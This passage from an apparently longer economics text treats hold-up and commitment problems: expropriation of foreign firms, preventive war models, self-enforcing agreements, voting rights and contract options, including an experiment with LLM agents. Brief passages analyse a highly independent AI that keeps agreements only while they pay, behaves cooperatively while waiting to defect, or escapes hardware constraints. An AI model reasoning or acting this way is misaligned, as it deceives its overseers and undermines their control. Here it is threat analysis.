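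### Why the seizures stopped

Governments almost stopped seizing foreign firms after the mid-1970s, and according to *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992* the decline continued into the 1990s. If countries keep learning, the obsolescing bargain should have led to increasing pressure on these firms over that period.

Andersson doubted that governments had found less conspicuous ways to take the same money. Between 1977 and 1982, the proportion of American-owned subsidiaries in developing countries that had to meet official requirements, such as exporting a minimum amount or employing local staff, fell from 11 to 9 per cent. The proportion that received incentives rose from 11.9 to 15 per cent. The subsidiaries paid a larger share of their income in tax, but their profits had fallen, so governments collected little or nothing extra in real terms. Andersson also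 doubted that governments had run out of firms worth seizing.

Andersson's own explanation is that countries compete for investors. Suppose a government would gain 20 by seizing a firm. If its neighbours leave foreign firms alone, new investors go to them, and the government loses future investment worth 30. If the neighbours are seizing firms too, investors have no safer place to go, and it loses only 10. The government therefore loses 10 overall if it seizes a firm alone, but gains 10 if it joins a wave of seizures. It can be stable for all the governments to seize firms or for none to, and a moderate change in circumstances could move them from the first situation to the second.

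He suggests that a change in bank lending caused this. Oil exporters deposited their surplus earnings with international banks from about 1974, and the banks looked for new borrowers. Developing countries that needed foreign currency could now borrow it cheaply if they had a reputation for keeping agreements. As some of them stopped seizing firms to protect that reputation, the rest became more conspicuous and had more investment to lose. This account also fits the years after 1982, when a debt crisis made lending scarce but the seizures did not resume.

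Andersson's statistical tests give the explanation some support. In a sample of 64 countries, slow economic growth was the main factor associated with seizures at the height of the wave. The danger of scaring off investors seemed to count for little, as he would expect when most countries are seizing firms at once. He calls such tests tentative and notes that a proper test of the two stable states would need yearly data on each country.

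The evidence that expropriation deters investors is weak. Direct investment in developing countries rose in the mid-1970s, when seizures peaked, and fell as seizures declined. Two studies in the 1970s found no significant negative effect of nationalisation on investment, one by comparing countries and the other by following them over time. Companies may have expected enough profit to cover the risk, like the firm that receives 150 for a mine that cost 100. Or the deterrent effect may not show up in the data. Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz pointed out in 1984 that a company that expects expropriation will not invest, so the countries where it is most likely may have nothing to seize.

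### Manufacturing and the bargains that held

The evidence for Vernon's theory is weaker in manufacturing than in mining. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and measured each side's bargaining success by how much of the subsidiary the parent company owned. He found that the outcome depended on what each side could offer the other, but that bargains in manufacturing had no inherent tendency to turn against the firm. Power could shift to the country if the technology was mature and the factory was not part of a worldwide production network. Where technology kept changing and such networks were spreading, the shift would be very slow, and the firm could even gain power.

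The measure is imperfect, because a company that owns 60 per cent of a subsidiary has done badly if it wanted all of it and quite well if it wanted two thirds. Mexico and Brazil supplied a third of the observations, although Kobrin's main findings did not change when he allowed for this. Comparing subsidiaries can show which kinds of firm keep control, but it is weaker evidence about how one firm's position changes over time.

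Part of the reason for the difference is that a manufacturer's assets are easier to move. Suppose the project in the mine example is a factory, and the firm could earn 20 a year by using the same machinery in another country. With its fallback at 20 instead of zero, the firm receives 40, 34, 28 and 22 in the first four years. In the fifth, the country could produce 48 alone and the firm could earn 20 elsewhere. Together that is more than the 60 they would produce by cooperating, so the firm leaves. Including the 20 it earns elsewhere in the fifth year, it has collected 144, well above its cost of 100, even though the country learned as quickly as before.

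The firm can also stay ahead by introducing methods the country has not yet learned. Suppose the machinery cannot be moved, but a new production method in the fourth year reduces the share of output the country could produce alone from 60 to 20 per cent, and that share recovers to 40 per cent in the fifth. The firm then receives 30, 24, 18, 24 and 18 over the five years, or 114 in all. It will invest if it can develop the method for less than 14.

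Vernon recognised that foreign firms could recover their initial advantage. Kobrin cites a passage in *Sovereignty at Bay* about industries where this happened because the technology became more demanding or the efficient scale grew. It also happened in oil, where drilling in deep water and extracting the last reserves from old fields required skills that producing countries did not have. Bargaining power therefore depends on the gap between the firm's abilities and the country's, and a country can learn a great deal without closing it.

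In *Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory*, Vachani (1995) followed American and European manufacturers in India for fifteen years after the government passed restrictive legislation, and found that their bargaining position weakened. He measured this by how much of their original ownership they kept, so his evidence is more about worsening terms than outright seizure. American companies kept a smaller proportion than British and other European ones.

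Vachani distinguishes how well a company does in a single negotiation from how well it preserves its position over several. Some factors that help a company get a large stake matter less for keeping it, or have a different effect. Eden and colleagues report that companies with more advanced technology and larger investments kept more over the long term. The technology result agrees with Kobrin's. The size result is harder to reconcile with the idea that sunk spending makes a firm vulnerable, but a larger project may be harder for a government to replace.

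Douglas Bennett and Kenneth Sharpe (1979) found the opposite of Vernon's sequence in the Mexican car industry. The government was strongest when the foreign manufacturers were still seeking access to the Mexican market. Once the firms were established, their leverage grew as they built ties with local suppliers and dealers. Mexico also continued to depend on them for new technology.

Andersson's distinction between two kinds of investment helps explain the government's early strength. A company that wants to sell cars in Mexico cannot supply them from a factory in Brazil if a tariff keeps out imports, so the Mexican government can make several companies compete for its market. A company that wants cheap labour or materials for export can look for them in many countries, so the countries have to compete for its investment.

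At the start, Mexico would have lost little by turning a manufacturer away. Suppose that after some years a closure would cost the country 20 in lost jobs and failing suppliers. If Mexico could not run the factory itself, its fallback would be −20, and the firm would receive 40 of the 60 instead of 30. The firm's investment tied it to Mexico, but investments by Mexican businesses also tied the country to the firm.

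### Repeated political bargaining

By the end of the 1990s, many scholars of international business thought Vernon's model was outdated. Few governments restricted foreign investment, most competed for it, and case studies suggested that companies generally kept the terms they had negotiated. Eden and colleagues wanted to keep the model but drop two of its assumptions, that the important bargain takes place when the firm enters and that its terms will then shift against the firm.

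In the political bargaining model, governments and firms negotiate repeatedly over policies that affect a whole industry. Each side's position depends on its goals, its resources and the constraints on it. As in Vernon's model, a resource gives its holder more bargaining power the more the other side needs it and the harder it is to get elsewhere. Unlike in Vernon's model, the two sides' goals need not conflict, since a government that wants its industries to compete internationally may want much the same as the firm. Firms also work with local partners and cultivate good relations with officials so that the government will not treat them as outsiders.

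The constraints include earlier agreements and third parties. Eden and Molot (2002), in *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains*, show how these worked in Canada's car industry, where General Motors, Ford and Chrysler had been dominant since the 1920s. The Auto Pact, a 1965 trade agreement with the United States, confirmed their position. When Honda, Toyota and Hyundai built factories in Canada in the 1980s, the government had another source of investment, but its commitments to the American companies limited what it could offer the newcomers. Eden and Molot studied nine policy decisions from this period and concluded that the results depended on rivalry between the firms, these earlier commitments, and whether the government saw a firm as foreign.

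Ramamurti (2001) argues in *The Obsolescing 'Bargaining Model'?* that a firm now negotiates with a host country under rules, including investment treaties, that the country has already settled with the firm's home government or through international bodies. A government that breaks its word to one company may therefore be in dispute with another state.

The political bargaining model covers many more cases than Vernon's, but it predicts less. Vernon said which side would gain and roughly why, so evidence from manufacturing could count against him. Eden and colleagues say the outcome will favour the side with more actual bargaining power, after allowing for goals, resources and constraints. Unless a researcher measures all of these beforehand, almost any outcome will fit the model. Eden and colleagues keep the obsolescing bargain as a special case, which they describe as useful but rare.

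Bhaumik and colleagues add something more definite, an account of what the government wants. In their account, a state gives some weight to the welfare of its population and some to the private benefits of its political elite. Democracies tend to put more weight on welfare, though there are many exceptions. The weight on private benefits can explain seizures that would make no sense if governments cared only about output. In the fifth year of the mine example, the country could produce 48 without the firm. Suppose the government also places a value of 15 on the benefits its supporters would get if it gave the mine to a local owner. Its fallback is then worth 63, which is more than the 60 that the mine yields under the foreign firm. That leaves no surplus to divide, so the government takes the mine.

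Vernon did not expect the calm to last. In his final book, *In the Hurricane's Eye* (1998), he compared it to the still centre of a storm. According to Eden, he worried that rapid privatisation in Latin America and large foreign-financed utility projects in Asia would expose companies to the treatment mining firms had received in the 1970s, with governments beginning to ask them, "What have you done for me lately?" A few years later, Eden and colleagues thought that disputes in Russia and Venezuela might be proving him right.

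### Mali and Niger since 2023

Recent disputes over gold and uranium in West Africa resemble the older ones. Mali's military government adopted a new mining code in 2023 that increased the share of a mine that the state and local investors could hold, and it pressed existing operators to accept new terms. The Canadian company Barrick, which owned 80 per cent of the Loulo-Gounkoto gold mines, resisted. The authorities detained some of its employees and seized about three tonnes of gold, and Barrick suspended production in January 2025. A Malian court put the mines under a temporary administrator in June. In November 2025, Barrick announced a settlement under which it would regain control of the mines.

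The dispute developed as gold prices rose to record levels, which fits the evidence from oil. The settlement also fits the mine example, in which a country does better by letting the firm continue on worse terms than by running the mine alone. But the mines stood idle for months before the two sides agreed, a loss that the bargaining formula leaves out.

Niger went further in June 2025, when its government announced that it would nationalise Somaïr, a uranium company in which the French state-controlled firm Orano held about 63 per cent and Niger held the rest. Somaïr had been mining since the early 1970s, so its investment had been sunk for decades and local staff had had as long to learn the work. Uranium prices had risen sharply, but relations with France had also collapsed after army officers seized power in July 2023. The political break explains the timing much better than any gradual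 improvement in Niger's ability to run the mine.

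## Why a party that is gaining power cannot promise to keep today's terms

The firm in the mine example did not build because it could not trust a promise from a country that was learning to run the mine alone. Political scientists have studied this commitment problem most closely as a cause of war, because no court can make a state keep its promises.

### Fear of the later peace

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war destroys wealth and there should be some settlement that both sides would prefer. They may fail to reach one because each conceals its strength or resolve. Fearon argued that they can also fail when neither hides anything, if one of them is becoming stronger. The rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is weak, so it would gladly promise to make modest demands later. But its rival knows that the rising state will demand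 as much as it can get once it is strong.

According to Fearon, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. It can have this fear without thinking that its rival is malicious or will ever attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled oil that the United States relied on.

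Suppose two sides divide a pie worth 1 in each of two periods. In the first period, the declining side can still stop the other from gaining power, but doing so causes damage that shrinks both pies to 0.8. In each period, the declining side would then get 0.6 and the rising side 0.2. If the declining side instead lets the shift happen, the rising side will be able to take 0.9 of the second pie without the declining side's agreement.

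| | Declining side, period 1 | Declining side, period 2 | Declining side, total | Rising side, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It halts the shift | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| It accepts the best believable offer | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| It accepts a binding promise of 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

To prevent a halt, the rising side can offer the declining side all of the first pie. It cannot convincingly promise more than 0.1 of the second, because by then it will be able to take the rest. The offer is worth 1.1 to the declining side and halting is worth 1.2, so the declining side halts. A binding promise of 0.25 of the second pie would leave both sides better off than a halt. But in the second period, the rising side would gain 0.15 by breaking that promise and would face no punishment afterwards.

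The rising side could prevent the halt by giving up some of its future strength. If it could then take only 0.75 of the second pie, the declining side could count on the other 0.25. Fearon sees this logic in European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, so they had less reason to attack it.

The example assumes that a halt lasts. If it held only for the first period, the declining side would get 0.6 and then 0.1, and would do better to accept the offer. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) similarly object that, as an account of war, the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem unless the fighting destroys one of the states.

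### Powell's condition

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition under which a shift in power makes peaceful agreement impossible. Two sides divide a pie worth 1 in each of infinitely many periods, and value the next period's pie at a fraction $\delta$ of the current one. Either side can use force to secure a share of all the future pies, but force destroys part of them. Let the fallbacks $M_1(t)$ and $M_2(t)$ be what the rising side and the declining side, respectively, can secure by force from period $t$ onwards. Let $B$ be the value of all the pies if neither side uses force.

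In the current period, the rising side can give away the whole pie. From the next period on, it can credibly offer only what is left after its own fallback, so its best offer is

$$1 + \delta\,[B - M_1(t+1)].$$

The declining side uses force if $M_2(t)$ is greater than this. Since $B$ equals $1 + \delta B$, the condition can be rearranged as

$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - [M_1(t) + M_2(t)].$$

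Conflict follows when the rising side's fallback grows from one period to the next by more than the surplus from not using force. In the two-period example, the fallback grows by 0.5, from 0.4 to 0.9, and the surplus is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, so conflict follows. If the fallback grows by no more than the surplus, a peaceful agreement may be possible, although the two sides could still fail to reach it because one of them is hiding its strength.

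How large the shift must be depends on what force costs. In Fearon's model, state A's chance of winning a war against state B is $p_1$ in the first year and $p_2$ in every later year, and a war costs B a single amount $c_B$. B attacks in the first year, even if A offers it the whole pie, when

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2.$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.9, B would lose one year's pie by fighting a war, and A's chance of winning will rise from 30 to 60 per cent. B expects 6 from fighting now and at most 3.7 from accepting a deal. Even a rise to 35 per cent would lead B to attack, because B would bear the loss from war once but would get a smaller share in every later year if it accepted. Powell prefers to assume that war destroys a fraction of everything the two states will ever divide. If it destroys a fifth and the states are very patient, B attacks only if A's chance of winning will rise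 by more than 25 percentage points.

### Slow shifts and small concessions

A shift of the same size may cause no conflict if it is slow, but a fast one can. Suppose there are four periods instead of two, and the rising side can take 0.9 of each pie after the first. If the declining side halts the shift in the first period, it gets 0.6 in every period, or 2.4 in all. If it does not, the best believable offer is the whole first pie and 0.1 of each later one, or 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.3, so it halts the shift.

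Now suppose the declining side loses power gradually. If it halts in the second period, it gets 0.5 in each remaining period. If it waits until the third, it gets 0.4, and if it waits until the fourth, 0.3. Each time, the rising side offers just enough to prevent a halt.

| Period | What the declining side would get per period by halting now | What it receives for not halting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
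| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The declining side receives 2.4 in total, the same as if it had halted at the start, while the rising side gets 1.6 instead of 0.8. There is no conflict, but by the end the declining side receives a third of what it did in the first period. It breaks even only because it demanded 0.9 at the start to make up for its future losses. If it had asked for the 0.6 it could have secured by halting, it would have received 2.1 in total.

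Sometimes the thing two sides are bargaining over is itself a source of power. In 1939, the Finnish government refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad. Fearon writes that the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. The Soviet Union invaded that winter.

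Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which such concessions usually do not lead to war. If each one changes the balance of power only slightly, the growing state makes a series of demands, and each time the other state does as well by giving in as by fighting. War results if one concession, such as a mountain pass, suddenly makes the growing state much stronger. If war destroys a fraction $d$ of what the states are dividing, Powell finds that war is certain only when the growing state's chance of winning jumps by at least $d/(1-d)$. A state could therefore give away most of its position through a series of small concessions, none of which was worth a war to prevent.

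The historical evidence that shifts in power cause wars is suggestive. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders were willing to risk a general war partly because they feared that Russia's army would keep growing. Russia could have promised not to push hard in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon does not claim that this fear alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

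Powell's account of the 1930s is better evidence that conflict need not come from ignorance. Britain made a series of concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and became less willing to make them as it learned more. If the two countries had fought only because they misjudged each other, better information should have made war less likely.

### Agreements that enforce themselves

Partners often keep agreements for years without a court to enforce them. An agreement is self-enforcing when each side keeps it because breaking it would leave that side worse off. Thomas and Worrall (1994), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, worked out the form of such an agreement between a foreign firm and a host country.

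Each year the firm invests an amount $I$, which produces output $r(I)$ and is then used up. The country is supposed to keep a payment $t$ and let the firm have the rest, but it can seize everything. If it does, the firm never invests there again, and the country cannot run the project itself. It therefore keeps the agreement if

$$t + \alpha V \ge r(I), \quad\text{or}\quad \alpha V \ge r(I) - t,$$

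where $V$ is the value of the payments it expects from next year on, and $\alpha$ is the fraction at which it values next year's money. The future gains from cooperation must be at least as large as the one-time gain from seizure. The firm must also expect to make a profit in future, or it will leave.

The agreement can hold only if it has no known final year. In a final year, $V$ would be zero and the country would seize the output, so the firm would not invest. The country would then have nothing to lose by seizing the output a year earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

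In an example from Thomas and Worrall's 1990 working paper of the same title, half of all years are bad and produce nothing. A good year produces $4\sqrt{I}$, and the most profitable investment is 1. If $\alpha$ is seven eighths and the firm sets the initial terms, their formulas give the following path.

| Good years so far | Investment | Output in a good year | Payment to country in a good year | Value of country's expected payments | Value of firm's expected profits |
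|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.03 | 0 | 1.81 | 5.57 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 2.61 | 0 | 2.32 | 5.43 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 3.36 | 0.25 | 2.98 | 4.97 |
| 3 or more | 1 | 4 | 0.89 | 3.56 | 4.44 |

The firm starts with about a quarter of the best investment because investing more would not be safe. In the first good year, the country could seize output worth 2.03. If it leaves the output alone, it can expect payments from next year on that will be worth 2.32 next year. Their value today is seven eighths of that, or 2.03, which is just enough to deter seizure. The firm pays nothing at first because a promised payment deters seizure until it is made. As the payments come closer, the country has more to lose, so the firm can safely invest more.

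The firm's prospects get worse from year to year, as Vernon expected. But the country has learned nothing, and because capital lasts only a year, it has no old investment to exploit. The two sides planned the change in advance because it gives the country a reason not to break the agreement. A decline in one party's terms can therefore be part of a working agreement.

A country that cares less about the future has less reason to keep the agreement. In this example, investment eventually reaches 1 if $\alpha$ is at least two thirds, but stops at about 0.83 if $\alpha$ is five eighths. The firm's threat never to return after a seizure is also hard to believe, because both sides would gain by starting again. Thomas and Worrall therefore consider a country that expects the firm to forgive it and offer the original terms again. In a simpler example with no bad years, this expectation raises the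 $\alpha$ needed for full investment from 0.5 to about 0.71, but investment and payments follow the same pattern.

### When the stronger side needs nothing more

Thomas and Worrall note that their results would be much the same if the country could run the project less efficiently than the firm. But the better it could do alone, the less it would lose by breaking the agreement. Suppose the stronger side gains $g$ a year from cooperating, compared with going it alone, and could gain $G$ once by breaking the agreement. It keeps the agreement if

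$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,g \ge G.$$

With $\delta$ at 0.9, the left side is $9g$. If $G$ is 10, a yearly gain of 2 is enough, because 18 is more than 10, but a gain of 1 is not. If $g$ is zero, the condition fails for any positive $G$, however much the stronger side cares about the future. The AI side would be in that position if its independence reached 100 per cent. No agreement with people would then be self-enforcing unless they could offer it something else or penalise it.

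A long record of keeping an agreement would offer little reassurance. Suppose the prize of 10 will still be there next year and the yearly gain from the agreement is 2. If the stronger side waits a year, it can collect the 2 and then take the 10, which is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 today. That is more than the 10 it could take now, so it will keep waiting until the yearly gain drops below about 1.1. Until then, it behaves exactly like a party that intends to keep its word permanently.

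### Voting rights as a lasting promise

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used the commitment problem to explain why European elites gave people the vote in the nineteenth century. Their paper *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) starts from the fact that the poor can threaten a revolution only at certain moments, such as during a depression or after a lost war. The elite can respond by raising wages or handing out money, but the poor know this will stop when the danger has passed. Giving them the vote changes who decides on taxes from then on.

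Suppose an economy produces 100 a year for ten years, of which workers usually get 20. This year they are able to revolt, which would damage the economy but get them 40 a year, or 400 in all. The elite could hand over all 100 this year, but the workers would expect only 20 in each of the other nine years, so the offer would be worth 280. If the workers had the vote, they could tax the elite and take, say, 50 every year, or 500 in all. The elite would keep 50 a year instead of losing everything.

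If workers could revolt every other year, the elite could go on paying them off, because the threat would keep coming back. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, built a welfare state without becoming fully democratic. A weaker party may therefore need formal rights most when its leverage is temporary.

In a 2014 study, Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that European countries tended to extend the vote after revolutions elsewhere in Europe. This supports the claim that elites gave up power because they felt threatened, but it does not show that the vote protects people after the threat is gone. In the preprint *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), the independent researcher Ova argues that elites redistribute exactly as much as they must to prevent a revolution. If that is right, redistribution still depends on the threat of revolution, even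 where people can vote.

Ova compares countries using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. In 2019, inequality before taxes and benefits was almost the same in the United States (0.505) and Finland (0.512). After taxes and benefits, it was 0.395 in the United States and 0.273 in Finland. Adults in both countries can vote, so the right to vote does not by itself determine how much a country redistributes. This does not show that the threat of revolution explains the difference, and Ova cautions that the similarity before taxes partly reflects differences in pensions and employment.

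In their later work, Acemoglu and Robinson also model a coup in which the elite takes the vote back. Democracy survives only if the elite would lose more from a coup than from the taxes it wants to avoid. The right to vote therefore needs enforcement too, which has to come from something other than the threat of revolution, since that has faded.

The history of voting in the American South shows that the same right can be worth almost nothing or a great deal, depending on who enforces it. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 prohibited states from denying anybody the vote because of race. After the federal government stopped enforcing it, southern states introduced literacy tests, poll taxes and other obstacles. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, although the amendment was still in force on paper. Under the Voting Rights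 Act of 1965, the federal government sent officials to register voters, and the proportion of Black adults registered in Mississippi rose from about 7 per cent to about 60 per cent in two years. The case does not test Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation of why elites extend the vote, because Congress did not pass the amendment to avoid a revolution by Black southerners.

Ordinary voters can usually rely on soldiers, police officers, judges and officials to carry out election results, and a government that ignores the results risks losing these people's cooperation. If AI systems did this work, the government could lose that reason to respect the vote. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) propose research on how people and machines can make commitments that overcome the temptation to break a deal, and they list reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware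 as ways to do so. Reputation works only on a party that still wants something from others, and a contract needs an enforcer. Hardware that physically prevented an AI from breaking an agreement would avoid both problems, but only while the AI could not alter or replace it.

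## Contract terms and other safeguards against renegotiation

A party that is losing leverage cannot rely on a promise, but it may be able to secure safeguards. These can improve the weaker side's fallback, worsen the stronger side's, or penalize the stronger side for departing from the agreed terms. Contract clauses can do some of this if a court will enforce them. Where courts are weak, firms and governments have turned to deposits, advance payment, gradual investment, allies and treaties.

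### An option to buy

The seller in the earlier example could spend 8 to raise the value of a unit from 10 to 22 for its only buyer. It chose not to, because it expected to get 11 for the adapted unit and 5 for the original. Suppose the two sign a contract before the seller decides whether to adapt the unit. The contract lets the buyer see the unit and then choose whether to buy it for 15. If the buyer declines, the contract bars the seller from ever selling it the unit at any price.

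A buyer who can see whether a unit has been adapted will pay 15 for an adapted one, worth 22, but not for an original one, worth 10. The seller therefore adapts, earning 15 − 8 = 7 instead of nothing. No court needs to know what the seller did, because whether the buyer pays already depends on it.

The option works partly by making the seller's position worse, since the seller gets nothing unless it adapts the unit, whereas without a contract it could do nothing and still get 5. Any price between 10 and 22 works here. At 9, the buyer would take even the original unit, so the seller would have no reason to adapt it, and at 23 the buyer would take neither version.

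The price of 15 protects the seller only if the contract rules out a later deal. If the buyer can let the option lapse and then offer its own price, the seller has already spent its 8, and neither side gets anything without a sale. With equal bargaining weights, they settle on 11 for the adapted unit, so the buyer saves 4 by letting the option lapse. They would settle on 5 for the original unit. The seller therefore ends up with 3 if it adapts and 5 if it does not, the same as with no contract.

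A clause that bans renegotiation is hard to keep. Once the option has lapsed, an adapted unit worth 22 lies unused, and both sides would gain by dropping the clause and agreeing on a price of 11. Neither would then ask a court to enforce it. Schmitz (2001), in *The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts*, reports that some theorists find it unrealistic that two parties could carry out a threat not to trade when they know they would gain from trading.

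Other theorists propose that the parties agree in advance on how they will renegotiate. If the seller had the right to make one final offer, it could ask for 22 and keep the whole return on its investment. Schmitz objects that a final offer has the same weakness as a ban on later deals, because if the buyer turned down 22, the seller would rather lower its price than leave the unit unsold.

Courts can also discourage hold-up by refusing to enforce the resulting agreements. Shavell's *Contracts, Holdup, and Legal Intervention* argues that the law may be right to void such agreements, particularly where one side engineered the situation, because that side would then gain nothing by doing so. In a 1902 American case, fishermen whom a company had taken to a remote part of Alaska refused to work without higher pay, and the manager, who could not replace them, agreed. The court held that the company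 did not have to pay the increase.

### Whose fallback the investment improves

A contract that the parties can renegotiate still matters because it determines what each side gets if renegotiation fails. Whether this protects an investment depends on which side the investment would benefit in that case.

Suppose the seller's investment makes the unit cheaper to produce instead of more valuable. The buyer values the unit at 30. The seller can make it for 20, or for 8 after spending 8 on better tools. With no contract, the gain from trade is 10 without the tools and 22 with them, so the seller's half rises from 5 to 11. The extra 6 does not cover the 8 spent on tools, so the seller does not buy them.

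Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, proposed giving the seller the right to decide whether to deliver, at payments fixed in advance. Suppose the price is 25. The seller earns 25 − 20 = 5 without the tools and 25 − 8 − 8 = 9 with them, so it buys them. It keeps the whole saving of 12 because it can insist on delivering at 25, whatever the buyer prefers. The result depends on a court being able to verify whether the seller delivered, which is much easier to prove than how much the seller invested.

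A contract for a fixed quantity can have a similar effect when nobody knows how much the buyer will need. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and the buyer will want 20 units, worth 10 each, in a good year and none in a bad one. The seller can spend 30 to cut its production cost from 6 a unit to 2. This saves 80 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, or 40 on average, so the investment is worthwhile. With no contract, the seller keeps half the saving, or 20 on average, so it does not invest.

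Now suppose they sign a contract for 10 units at 8 each. In a good year, the seller keeps the whole saving of 40 on the contracted units and half the saving on the other 10, for a total of 60. In a bad year, the buyer pays the seller to release it from the contract. The seller's alternative is to deliver 10 unwanted units, which the investment has made 40 cheaper to produce. Because the two sides split the gain from not producing them, the seller ends up 20 better off than if it had not invested. The average of 60 and 20 is 40, which equals the value of the investment.

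Edlin and Reichelstein (1996), in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, call the shortfall in good years a "holdup tax" and the excess in bad years a "breach subsidy". The parties must choose the quantity that balances the two. A contract for all 20 units would bring the seller 60 on average, so the seller would invest even at a cost of 50, which is more than the investment saves.

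Their result holds under either of the usual legal remedies when only one party invests. A court can order the parties to perform the contract, which requires it to observe only delivery and payment. Or it can make the party that breaks the contract pay for the other's losses, which requires it to estimate the injured party's costs or benefits. When both parties invest, damages generally fail to give both the right incentives, but an order to perform can do so under further conditions.

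Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, reached a very different conclusion about "cooperative" investments, which directly benefit the other side, as when the seller adapts the unit for the buyer. If a contract obliges the buyer to take the unit for 15, the seller gets 15 whether or not it adapts, and the buyer gets all of the added 12. The seller would have more reason to adapt without a contract, because adapting would then bring it an extra 6. Che and Hausch conclude that if the parties cannot commit themselves not to renegotiate, they can do no better than to sign nothing and bargain afterwards.

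Schmitz notes that the conclusion assumes the parties share the gain from renegotiating. If the renegotiation procedure gives one party the whole gain, a contract can still protect one side's cooperative investment.

An ordinary contract is enough for a supplier that lowers its own costs, provided a court will enforce delivery, but a supplier that makes its product more useful to one customer needs a contract that neither side can renegotiate. An engineer who spends years making an AI system more productive for its owner is like the second supplier, because her work adds to what the owner has without raising what she could earn elsewhere.

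### People and AI agents in the same game

Two experiments tested these predictions with the figures from the seller's example. *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment with 960 participants, in which each pair played once. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from October, reports an experiment in which agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol played the game.

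The buyer has much more power in these games than in the worked example. Where the parties can still bargain, the buyer names one price and the seller can only accept or reject it. Once the seller has adapted the unit, the buyer can offer 1, and the seller loses 7 by accepting or 8 by refusing. Theory therefore predicts that the seller will not invest unless the contract rules out a later offer.

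| Contract | Human pairs in which the seller invested | AI pairs in which the seller invested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% (22 of 53) | 0 of 288 |
| None, but the rules mention 15 as a usual price | not tested | 0 of 288 |
| Compulsory sale at 15 | 23.4% (15 of 64) | 0 of 288 |
| Option at 15, after which the buyer may offer its own price | 67.2% (43 of 64) | 0 of 288 |
| Option at 15, with no later deal | 90.9% (50 of 55) | 288 of 288 |

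The agents played 1,440 games, set in 32 kinds of business, such as fitting a water treatment unit to an aquarium's tanks. Sellers invested in every game with the strict option and in no other games. Under the compulsory sale, every buyer refused to sign because it expected to pay 15 for a unit worth 10. Wherever the buyer could name a price, it almost always offered 0 or 1.

People behaved quite differently. Two fifths of the human sellers invested with no contract at all, perhaps because they trusted the buyer to be fair. The renegotiable option raised investment by about 26 percentage points, though in theory it is worthless. General fairness does not easily explain the increase. The buyer is equally free to set the price after the investment with or without the option, so people who simply care about the other side's payoff should behave the same in both cases.

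Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the explanation may be Hart and Moore's 2008 idea that people may treat the terms of a contract as a reference point for what each side is entitled to, and may retaliate when they get less. A seller who has adapted the unit and knows that the contract says 15 may reject an offer of 1, even though refusing costs it 1. A buyer who expects this will pay more, and a seller who expects the buyer to pay more will invest. A contract would then raise the cost of breaking the deal even without a court, because the other side would be angry enough to refuse.

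A later experiment supports the idea that contracts have such an effect. Bartling and Schmidt (2012), in *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, compared people renegotiating a contract with people in an equivalent bargaining position who had never signed one. Having a contract had a large effect on how people bargained, beyond its effect on what they would get if talks failed.

Yao and colleagues checked several other explanations for the agents' behaviour. One was that the main instructions, which told each agent to maximise its principal's profit, could by themselves produce textbook play. In a follow-up of 1,152 games, they removed the profit instruction from half the games and stopped asking sellers in any game to work out their expected revenue before deciding. Sellers still adapted in every game with the strict option and in none with the renegotiable option or no contract. The change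 was modest, however, because the agents still had the role of sales or procurement agent for a company, and one of the two sets of wording still described the results as profit.

No seller had adapted under the renegotiable option, so the researchers could not observe whether buyers would have rewarded one who did. They instead told buyer agents that the seller had adapted and asked what they would pay. No buyer used the option, and none offered more than $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000, or $66,000 in the games with tripled amounts.

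The agents might also have remembered from their training that options solve hold-up. To test this, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that the option price was below the value of the original unit. The buyer would then buy it anyway, and adapting it would only waste money. None of the 48 sellers in these games adapted the unit, so they were not adapting whenever the price covered the cost. In other games, the price was above the value of the original unit but below the cost of adapting it. A seller who checked only that the buyer would refuse the original unit would adapt it and lose money. Only nine of these games, all with an Opus seller, reached the decision whether to adapt, and none of the nine sellers did.

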